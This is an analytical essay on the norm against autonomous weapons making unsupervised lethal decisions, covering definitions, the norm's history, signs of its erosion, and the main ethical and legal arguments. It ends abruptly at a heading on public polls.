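# Machines that make unsupervised lethal decisions: the norm against them and how it is weakening

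## The norm and the terms used to state it

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once a person has activated it. To select is to pick out a particular target, and to engage is to apply force to it. Armed forces have used simple weapons of this kind for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and ships. As sensors and software improved, engineers, lawyers, campaigners and governments began to object to where the technology was heading. Their objection grew into the norm that a machine should not decide, without human supervision, whether a person lives or dies. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressing this view in May 2025: "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines."

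Briefly stated, the norm forbids machines to make unsupervised lethal decisions. People who agree on this can still disagree about almost any particular weapon, because each of the main words is vague.

A machine need not use artificial intelligence to fall under the norm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts technically rudimentary devices as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The machine's boundaries are also unclear. A drone may get its target from software in a command post a hundred kilometres away, and a definition that covers only the drone will leave out that software. A July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, raises this as a coming problem for US rules.

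Whether a weapon counts as "unsupervised" depends on what a supervisor has to do. Approving each attack is supervision. Watching a screen with a cancel button within reach arguably is too, and some officers would include testing a weapon thoroughly and limiting where it can fly. Many states and campaigners want meaningful human control, under which a person understands, limits and can answer for each use of force. The standard in US military policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser and does not require a person to approve each attack. Neither phrase has an agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that their phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting.

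The most troublesome term is "decision." The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, even if the weapon's proponents say that the machine decides. It has a good legal reason to insist on this, because the laws of war bind people, and a commander who could say "the machine decided" might escape blame. Yet the ICRC also accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. So in the everyday sense, something other than the commander decides who dies. It is clearer to use that everyday sense, in which a lethal decision is a choice, by a person or a machine, that determines whether force or a moving vehicle will kill someone. A machine can make such a choice without understanding anything, and the commander can still be responsible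 for it.

"Lethal" might describe a weapon's purpose or only its effect. A drone designed to find and attack tanks targets the vehicle, but there are usually three or four people inside. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others, which would give the tank crew less protection. Driverless cars belong in the same discussion because they may have to brake or swerve within a second, and that choice can determine whether someone dies. Their automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no person expected to watch the road. No one intends a car to kill, so a death on the road is a failure of the system or an accident it could not avoid, whereas a death in an attack may be intended.

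### The steps of an attack

Military writers use "kill chain" to mean the sequence that ends in a strike. Dividing it into small steps is useful because a machine may do some and a person others.

Suppose a commander expects enemy tanks to come down a valley road at night and has an armed drone that can circle above the road for an hour. A person or a machine has to find a target (a warm object moving on the road), identify it (a tank, not a tractor), select it (this tank rather than the one behind), approve the attack, strike, and assess the result, including who else was hurt. A person is in the loop if the drone cannot attack until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the drone will attack by itself but the person is watching and can stop it. People are out of the loop if no one can step in after launch.

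| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | People out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Drone's camera | Drone's camera | Drone's camera |
| Identify | Software suggests "tank"; the sergeant checks the picture | Software | Software |
| Select | Sergeant | Software | Software |
| Approve | Sergeant, by pressing a button | Sergeant, by not cancelling within ten seconds | Commander, in advance, by launching the drone |
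| Strike | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Assess | Sergeant, from the video | Sergeant, from the video | No one, until a patrol or another drone gets there |

In every column of the table, the machine carries out the strike. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. Supporters of the norm raise few objections to it, since their concern is with the middle rows of the table.

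In the on-the-loop column, the machine goes ahead unless the sergeant objects, so the sergeant's control depends entirely on having ten seconds to act. If the software allowed only half a second, the sergeant would still be "on the loop" by the usual definition but could do nothing useful. The same worry applies to the in-the-loop column if the sergeant has forty pictures to check and presses the button each time.

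When humans are out of the loop, the commander gives approval at launch. That approval covers a type of object, a stretch of road and an hour, rather than the particular tank that the camera later picks up. It may also mistakenly cover a family who comes down the road on a tractor with a hot engine. The ICRC therefore holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether it is lawful. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. A commander might manage that for an empty valley road over one hour, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a town over a whole day.

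### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, though diplomats and scholars have relied heavily on the American one, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes. It comes from a policy document that the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The White House ordered another review of the document in mid-2026. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC defines it as one that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention".

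These are nearly the same sentence. The original American text, which the Federation of American Scientists reported the week after its release, had "a human operator" where the new one has "an operator". The edit is less alarming than it looks, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The ICRC's "engage" replaces a plainer phrase, "apply force to", from its earlier statement *Autonomous weapons*.

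Both definitions include weapons with a person on the loop. The Pentagon calls these operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's examples include the close-in guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The norm as stated permits such weapons if the supervision is real. People who say they oppose "autonomous weapons" often mean only the unsupervised kind, or only those that attack people, which causes a lot of confusion.

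According to the ICRC, once such a weapon is activated, its sensor measures something in the environment, such as heat, shape, weight, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the measurement matches a stored "target profile". The profile describes a class of things, so the user cannot know which member of the class the weapon will hit.

The Pentagon also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, provided that an operator keeps control of the selection. This roughly matches having a person in the loop. The weak point is the term "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent toward a tank formation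 that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may then search for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, software is doing most of the selecting, but the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous.

The ICRC draws the boundary in about the same place. Its definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has defined. It also excludes target-proposing software, which recommends people or objects to attack and leaves the approval to a person.

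A weapon's category can also depend as much on orders as on engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change in orders could make the same aircraft autonomous instead of semi-autonomous, and an outside observer would have trouble telling the difference.

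Some older weapons also fit these definitions. In 1943 German and Allied navies began to use torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Such a torpedo homes on whatever its sensor picks up, so German submarine crews had orders to dive and go silent after firing in case it turned toward them. The US directive still classes "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is within the sensor's view when the sensor switches on.

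A mine fits the definition even better. The person who lays it does not know who will step on it, and the mine selects and engages its target when someone does. The ICRC therefore calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense excludes them from its directive, although nothing in its definition rules them out. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, was arguably a fully autonomous weapon under the department's definition, which was written two decades later.

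### How old the norm is

If a mine makes lethal decisions, armies were breaking the norm long before anyone stated it, which could suggest that there was never much of a norm. Defenders can answer that the norm rests on an older custom. According to the ICRC, militaries have typically limited autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of their effects on civilians.

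Armies did keep autonomous weapons away from people, but this custom is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks. Until recently no machine could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, so armies gave up little by following it, and outside observers could not tell whether they did so on principle or because the machines were not capable enough. The norm in its present form, as a principle about who may decide, is better dated to the period from 2009 to 2014.

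In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with a physicist and two philosophers. The small group of academics wanted governments to discuss limits on armed robots before the robots were in service. At the time, most public argument about drones concerned remotely piloted aircraft, whose weapons are fired by a person far away.

The campaign reached a wider audience in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. It called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before states could develop them, and it sorted weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons is dated two days later. A few months earlier, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in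 military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Weeks later Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council. He asked states to halt the testing, production and use of what the report called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on rules. One of his arguments was that a machine without morality or mortality should not hold power over life and death. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* records that the Movement first called on states to consider the humanitarian impact of these weapons in 2013.

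In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to take up the issue. They first met on it in Geneva in May 2014, for an informal exchange with invited experts. The meeting had no power to negotiate, but from then on governments had to have a position on the subject.

### Norms, taboos and signs of erosion

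Political scientists use "norm" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines it as a standard of right or wrong for how some group of actors should behave. The norm is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. States might refrain from an act for years because it is expensive or useless, even if no norm forbids it.

A taboo is an especially forceful prohibition on an act that people see as dangerous to them or their society. Tannenwald studies the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons. She describes it as a "bright line" and says that anyone who crosses it immediately enters a new world, with consequences no one can foresee. It is a taboo partly because people believe it is one and talk about it that way. As it grew stronger, people also came to take it for granted, so leaders hardly considered uses that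 their predecessors had thought plausible.

Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo shows that a useful weapon does not always win acceptance. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Instead, a taboo developed against using them. In Tannenwald's account, it was driven mainly by a grassroots movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons, against steady American resistance. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, doubt that the taboo did much, since fear of retaliation would produce the same restraint. Their doubt has some support, because US leaders did not find nuclear use unthinkable, at least in the taboo's early years. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) points out that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using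 atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that in 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan for the Berlin crisis whose last phase was general nuclear war.

The people who objected to autonomous weapons after 2009 resemble the antinuclear movement Tannenwald describes, and the argument has split in a way she also describes, between those who hold that technology is neutral and only its use matters and those who hold that the weapon itself is wrong. But the nuclear taboo had the advantage that everyone can tell whether a nuclear bomb has gone off. Weapons range gradually from homing torpedoes to drones that pick out a person, with no obvious place to draw the line. By Tannenwald's criteria, the norm against unsupervised lethal machines is not a taboo, though its supporters would like it to become one.

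Scholars do not agree on how to measure whether a norm is weakening. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes rival approaches based on a norm's legal standing, compliance with it, or how far states agree about it. These approaches often lead to competing conclusions. The four signs below are a working checklist that draws on this research, not an established scale.

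1. Someone does the forbidden act. One breach settles little. Tannenwald, in *The Great Unraveling*, a later essay on nuclear norms, writes that noncompliance need not invalidate a norm but that growing noncompliance erodes it over time, and that scholars dispute how much it takes.

2. Those who do it defend it openly. A government or company that denies a breach still treats the norm as something it would be embarrassed to break. When the Turkish manufacturer STM disputes the claim that its Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya, the denial is modest evidence that the norm has some force. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and to hold when the quarrel is only about how they apply and does not become permanent. "Our drone is not really autonomous" is a quarrel about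 application. "Machines should make this decision" attacks the core.

3. Governments or manufacturers narrow the definitions to permit it. This is the hardest sign to spot, because the norm's wording can stay the same while "supervised" or "selected by an operator" comes to cover more and more. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that scholars have paid too much attention to deliberation and too little to practice, and that the use of these weapons may itself shift what people regard as appropriate.

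4. Nobody pays a price for it. A price could be a prosecution, sanctions, a lost contract, engineers who resign, or public condemnation by states whose opinion matters to the offender.

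## Arguments that a machine should not decide to kill, and the replies

Whether the norm's weakening matters depends on how good the reasons for it are. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three groups: that the machines cannot obey the law of war, that killing needs human judgment however well the machines perform, and that the weapons would have bad effects, for example on global stability. The bad effects may matter most, but other weapons have them too. Remotely piloted drones also make war easier to wage for the side that owns them, even though a person chooses their targets. The four arguments below are about the decision to kill.

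A useful test of each argument is whether it would forbid even a machine that fought a just war perfectly, never hitting a civilian and killing no more soldiers than it had to. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection that passes this test "deontological". Other objections may be good, but engineers could one day answer them.

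### Dignity

1. Nobody may take a life unless a human being has first weighed what is at stake in taking it.
2. When an autonomous weapon picks its target, no human has weighed that particular life, and the machine cannot, because it has no grasp of what a life is.
3. So an autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills, even if that person is an enemy soldier whom another soldier could lawfully have shot.

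Christof Heyns argued in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no amount of technical skill can make it right. He called this an "overriding consideration". In his view, a human being somewhere has to make the decision and bear moral responsibility for each death. When he presented the report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argued that the question of dignity remains even after one has asked whether the machines can target lawfully. Some governments have since taken up his reasoning in the CCW talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

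Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, uses the same idea to argue that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro compares this to a trial. Even if software reached more accurate verdicts than judges, a defendant would still have the right to put the case to a human who can ask whether the rule fits the circumstances. Asaro thinks that someone a state is about to kill is owed at least that much consideration.

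The obvious reply is that an artillery shell doesn't understand what a life is either. A gunner who fires at map coordinates fifteen kilometres away may know nothing about the people there. Skerker and colleagues report that critics have found most of the features said to set autonomous weapons apart in ordinary long-range weapons too: the person who authorises the attack is unsure what it will do, the victims are not fixed in advance, and killer and victim have no relationship. *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls the supposed difference in respect between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

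Critics also object that dignity is too vague to settle the matter. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes it as "an essentially open concept" that lets fierce adversaries use the same language. This is useful in a UN declaration, but not when the adversaries disagree about what dignity forbids. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that opponents of autonomous weapons have not agreed on any feature that is common to all such weapons, unique to them, and always offensive to dignity. And if dignity concerns how people die, it may favour the machines. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly without medical care.

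Critics of the dignity argument often cite mines alongside shells, but mines are a poor example for them because someone who believes the argument can condemn both mines and autonomous weapons. Heyns gives the dignity objection as one reason states banned landmines. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also holds that mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Shells are the harder case because hardly anyone wants to condemn all artillery.

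Skerker and colleagues have the best answer to it. They argue that people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to enemies who can bear the same duties they do. A soldier who fires a gun does the targeting, but an autonomous weapon targets people itself, so a commander who sends one has passed on a permission to attack that the commander had no right to transfer. They compare the commander to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm.

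This argument does distinguish the drone from the shell. But it relies on the disputed theory that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other, and Skerker and colleagues offer it to explain why people recoil from these weapons, not to persuade sceptics. It also isn't clear why soldiers would want such a term in their bargain, since a soldier trying to surrender might well prefer to face a machine that can recognise surrender than an artillery barrage.

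No one has made the dignity argument work as a claim about the victim without relying on a theory that many philosophers reject. Two related claims are stronger, one about mercy and the other about the people who use the weapons. Heyns observes that soldiers sometimes show "grace and compassion" beyond what the law requires, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum never will. Lawfare argues that the greatest threat to dignity is a changed relationship between weapons and their operators, who may feel less responsible for the destruction, and *Crimes of dispassion* argues that such weapons dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill. Both claims are partly predictions about behaviour, so evidence could count against them.

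### Responsibility

Sparrow asks the reader to imagine an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The machine had its reasons: perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted to frighten the onlookers. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow's argument, which Skerker and colleagues set out in numbered steps, is roughly this:

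1. It is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmer, who could neither control nor predict what the machine would choose.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commander, who did not control the choice either.
4. We cannot blame the machine, because we cannot punish it.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
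6. So it is wrong to wage war with such machines.

The first premise is about respect. Sparrow thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone should answer for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". He allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but he rules out any weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow does not hold the programmer responsible, because a machine that learns from experience will come to act on that experience as well as on its original code. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. We could switch off or destroy the machine, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that we would owe it an apology if it proved innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so an army that built it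 to avoid risking soldiers' lives would again be risking the lives of persons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's premise about punishment, though most replies to him do not address it.

Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the situation in which a machine is independent enough to escape its commander's control but cannot answer for its actions. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that the commander does not control, but we cannot properly punish the child for them.

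Most of the argument is over the commander, and critics have tried three ways of closing the gap.

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes officers liable for crimes they should have prevented. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports that the law professor Peter Margulies would apply it to autonomous weapons, and that another scholar, Hollis, would hold states and their representatives accountable for these weapons as they already are for their armies. The doctrine covers a commander who "knew or should have known" that a subordinate was planning a crime, but Heyns argues that few commanders will understand the software well enough for this test to apply.

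Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm without proof of fault, as manufacturers often do for dangerous products. In principle, it would compensate victims, but Heyns notes that they would have to sue in a foreign country, usually without the money to do so. A manufacturer's payment also would not meet Sparrow's demand that someone be morally responsible for the death.

The last proposal is that the commander knowingly accepts the risk. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Sparrow had considered a similar idea. He says armies already treat long-range artillery this way, since the officer who orders the fire accepts that some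 shells will land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer is then punished for the weapon's choice.

It is hard to see why holding an officer responsible is unfair if the officer volunteered. Ministers resign over failures they did not cause, and nobody thinks this is unjust. Sparrow's argument also faces the problem that if a weapon is so independent that no one can predict whom it will attack, launching it near people is reckless, and we blame people for recklessness. The case against whoever launched the weapon gets stronger as the weapon becomes less predictable. A gap in responsibility remains only where the weapon had tested well, the commander had good reason to trust it, and it did something terrible anyway. That looks more like the accidents Sparrow allows for.

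He also limits his conclusion, a point that people who cite him tend to overlook. Existing autonomous weapons, he writes, "remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry". His argument applies to machines with something like their own purposes. A drone that strikes whatever matches a stored heat signature has no such purposes, and the person who launched it can answer for the result. Skerker and colleagues add that two of them have questioned whether the argument would apply to a flawless machine, since it is hard to see why it should matter that nobody could be blamed for a mistake that never happens.

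The practical worry about responsibility is better founded than the philosophical one. Dozens of people contribute to each of these weapons, armies are slow to punish their own, and blame may fall on a nominal supervisor who had no real control. Heyns suggests naming the responsible person before the weapon is used, fitting it with recorders, and reviewing the footage of every lethal attack. On the evidence so far, the responsibility argument gives good support to such rules but rather little to a ban.

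### The law of war

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker distinguishes soldiers from civilians, judges that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive for the military gain, and takes feasible precautions to reduce it.
2. These judgments depend on context in ways that a machine cannot handle.
3. So it is unlawful to leave them to a machine.

Lawyers call the three duties distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction is nearly a simple sorting task when soldiers wear uniforms and fight in open country. It gets much harder when civilians join in the fighting, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part. The ICRC's guidance, which Asaro goes through, sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. It must cause the harm directly, in one step.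 And it must be meant to help one side and hurt the other, which excludes a man defending his family from looters. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of intentions, "something a robot could not do".

Proportionality is even harder to program, since there is no set way to weigh a bridge against a number of civilian lives, and the bridge's military value can disappear within days. Lawyers fall back on what a reasonable commander would have done in good faith. Heyns left open whether anyone could program a machine to apply such standards.

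Human Rights Watch also relies on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch reads this as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience. Other lawyers read it only as a reminder that an act is not permitted merely because no treaty mentions it. The clause does not specify how to determine what the public conscience dictates. Asaro relied on his own conversations with the public and with officers, but pollsters have since asked the question directly.

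Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, accepts the legal duties but denies that machines must be bad at meeting them. He proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that would encode the laws of war as constraints and block any attack that broke them. A machine would not act out of fear or revenge. A soldier who meets a stranger in a doorway may fire to survive, but a robot can wait, move closer and, as Heyns reports the argument, "shoot second". According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin asks only that the machine do better than the average human soldier. The main evidence that this bar is low is a 2006 US Army survey of troops in the Iraq War, in which soldiers admitted to abuses, reported others and often did not know what a war crime was.

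The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the law, but it provides no evidence about whether machines would obey it. Some human weaknesses can also protect civilians. Frightened soldiers sometimes run away, and decent ones sometimes refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Heyns notes the saying that robots do not question their commanders. That obedience is an advantage under a careful commander, but it would remove one of the few remaining checks on a murderous one.

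The legal scholar Michael Schmitt answered Human Rights Watch differently, arguing that existing law is enough. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in a naval battle far from land, and the law already forbids commanders to use it where civilians are present. Heyns comes fairly close to this view. He thought a machine might meet the legal standard if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but might fail it if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Enforcement is weak, however. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons for legality, but each state reviews its own and need not publish the result.

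Asaro's reply to both men does not depend on how good the machines get. He says the law requires a person to consider the lives an attack may take, not just a correct output, and a machine that hits all the right targets still hasn't considered them. This turns the legal argument back into the dignity argument, with the same problem about shells.

Without that move, the argument depends on what machines can do. It is strong in a crowded town but weak on the open sea. It was also stronger in 2012, when Human Rights Watch could say flatly that robots would never read intentions. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, which favours a ban, warns campaigners against relying on distinction because a "technological fix" could remove the objection. The objection also implies that attacking soldiers with these machines is fine as long as civilians are safe.

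### Should weapons be required to carry AI?

If machines may come to identify targets better than gunners, the legal argument against autonomous weapons can become an argument for requiring them. The law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. An unguided shell can't change course if a school bus pulls up where it is going to land, but a weapon with a camera and software to recognise a bus could turn away. Once that software is cheap and reliable, the argument goes, using a weapon without it is a failure to take a feasible precaution, so armies should be obliged to use weapons that have it.

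Heyns takes this possibility seriously. If machines could follow the law better than people, he writes, there might be a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups have argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of cruder ones. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, made a similar point about remote-controlled weapons and robots in a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes. A related argument concerns the safety of the attacker's own troops. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Bradley Strawser defends the use of remotely piloted drones in a just war by a "principle of unnecessary risk": a commander should not expose soldiers to danger that serves no purpose. If that principle justifies remotely piloted drones, it may also justify autonomous ones.

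Asaro replies that a machine can show a person anything it detects, so if software is better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, the army should give soldiers the software and let them decide. That works well enough when a person has time to decide and a radio link to the weapon, but there is neither in the last two seconds of an artillery shell's flight.

Even for the shell, though, the argument proves less than its supporters want. It makes a strong case for AI that can call off an attack, but the case for AI that selects targets needs separate evidence. A weapon that can only call off an attack never decides to kill anyone, because the commander has already chosen the target and the software can only prevent deaths. The norm does not prohibit such a weapon, and it is difficult to think of a good moral objection to requiring one. But a missile that turns away from the bus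 and looks for something else to hit is selecting a target, and sparing the bus is no evidence that it will choose well.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and the same Bradley Strawser designed the last argument to apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

1. In war, whoever decides whether someone lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines do not have.
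3. So a machine should not make such decisions.

Purves and his colleagues support their argument mainly with a story, which *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in killing but does not see it as bad either. He likes following orders, obeys the laws of war, and kills many enemy soldiers. Purves and his colleagues say that if sending this man to the front troubles us, sending a machine that is like him in the relevant way should trouble us too.

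Real armies provide a better test than the sociopath. One conscript shoots an enemy machine-gunner because his sergeant will have him jailed if he doesn't. The next man in the trench fires because he hates foreigners. Both hit a lawful target in a just war of defence. We may think less of the second man, but few people would say he was forbidden to shoot, or that his side should have lost the position rather than let him. A soldier's reasons seem to affect our opinion of him much more than they affect whether the killing was permissible.

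Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to make the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so if most soldiers kill from evil motives, the argument favours replacing them with machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further, arguing that it is better to send a machine that cannot act for bad reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Troops would be preferable only if the army were an idealised one. Dombrovszki adds that just war theory has traditionally required right intention of those who start a war, but not usually of every soldier.

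A defender can say that tolerating a few bad soldiers is different from adopting a policy of sending only bad soldiers. This distinction has some merit, but a state that drafts a million people also adopts a policy, and it knows that many of them will fire mainly to avoid punishment.

The argument also has an odd result for mines. An ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims, so the objection that a machine chooses without the right reasons doesn't apply to it. The objection would begin to apply if the mine were made intelligent enough to spare children. This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, which is presented as one consideration that others can outweigh. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes both it and Sparrow's argument as cases for *pro tanto* (outweighable) impermissibility. But sparing a few civilians would outweigh this consideration, so it cannot support much of a norm,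 and the argument is the weakest of the four.

### The same arguments on the road

Driverless cars also make lethal decisions, but most people who fear autonomous weapons do not fear the cars in the same way. Dombrovszki thinks this is a double standard. He argues that almost every objection to the weapons applies equally to the cars, so we should accept both or neither. He is right that some of the objections apply equally to both.

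The dignity argument mostly does not apply to self-driving cars. We expect a driver to brake for a pedestrian without first weighing the worth of the pedestrian's life, and a car that hits someone has not selected that person to die. Asaro wants the law to establish that automated processes cannot give due consideration "when a human life is at stake". Taken literally, that principle would rule out automatic emergency braking, so it has to be limited to deliberate killing. The dignity objection would apply in full, however, if a manufacturer programmed its cars to choose between two pedestrians by age or apparent wealth, because the cars would then be applying something very like a target profile.

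The responsibility gap also arises with self-driving cars. When a learning system causes a death that its makers did not foresee, the blame could again fall on the machine, the people who built it or the person who put it to use. Dombrovszki points out that philosophers who write about cars treat this as a problem to solve, while those who write about weapons treat it as grounds for a ban. But Sparrow's first premise concerns what we owe to people we kill on purpose, so it is much less convincing on the road. After an accident, compensation and repair of the fault meet much of what we owe, and liability rules can provide both.

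The legal argument still has force, but it depends on evidence. Dombrovszki doubts that driving in a city is easier for software than telling soldiers from civilians, since traffic also has unwritten rules, police officers who wave cars through red lights, and pedestrians where no pedestrian should be. Driving is certainly easier in one respect, because pedestrians want the car to recognise them, while guerrillas have every reason to look like civilians. Companies can also compare their cars' crash rates per mile with those of human drivers on the same streets, but no army has published comparable figures for its autonomous weapons.

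The remaining objection is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but this applies to a driverless car as much as to a drone. Purves and his colleagues anticipated this and answered that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely face lethal choices. Dombrovszki replies to the second point that most of the people an autonomous weapon kills would be legitimate targets, so only the wrongful deaths should count in the comparison. The point about purpose is better, but it concerns why people built the machine, not how the machine decides. Purves and his colleagues also say they would not be greatly concerned if their argument ruled out driverless cars. They should be, because it would also rule out many human drivers. A driver with half a second to avoid a child brakes before thinking of any reason, and so does not act on a moral one.

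## What surveys and experiments show about public attitudes

A norm can survive weak arguments if enough people hold it firmly. People who regard killing by machine as taboo will reject it whatever its benefits, while those who merely prefer that a human decide will accept it once the benefits are large enough.

An ordinary opinion poll can't distinguish people who hold a taboo against these weapons from people whose opposition depends on the weapons' benefits, since both say they are opposed. To tell them apart, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, varying the weapon's benefits, such as fewer dead civilians or safer troops. People with a taboo should give much the same answer whichever version they read.

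In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked 1,046 American adults to judge military strikes that varied at random in the weapon used, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of the strike (*Too brutal for war*, 2026). Civilian deaths mattered most. But when deaths and effectiveness were equal, people still preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a weapon they found acceptable over a more effective or less deadly strike with a weapon they disliked. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but the same design would show where they fall in the ranking.

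A taboo can allow some exceptions and still be a taboo. Allison and colleagues recount that some well-known earlier experiments found little sign of a nuclear taboo among ordinary Americans, who judged nuclear strikes largely by how well they would work. Leaders may observe a taboo that voters do not share. Surveys are therefore good evidence about the public but only weak evidence about what generals and ministers will do.

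### Polls that ask a plain question

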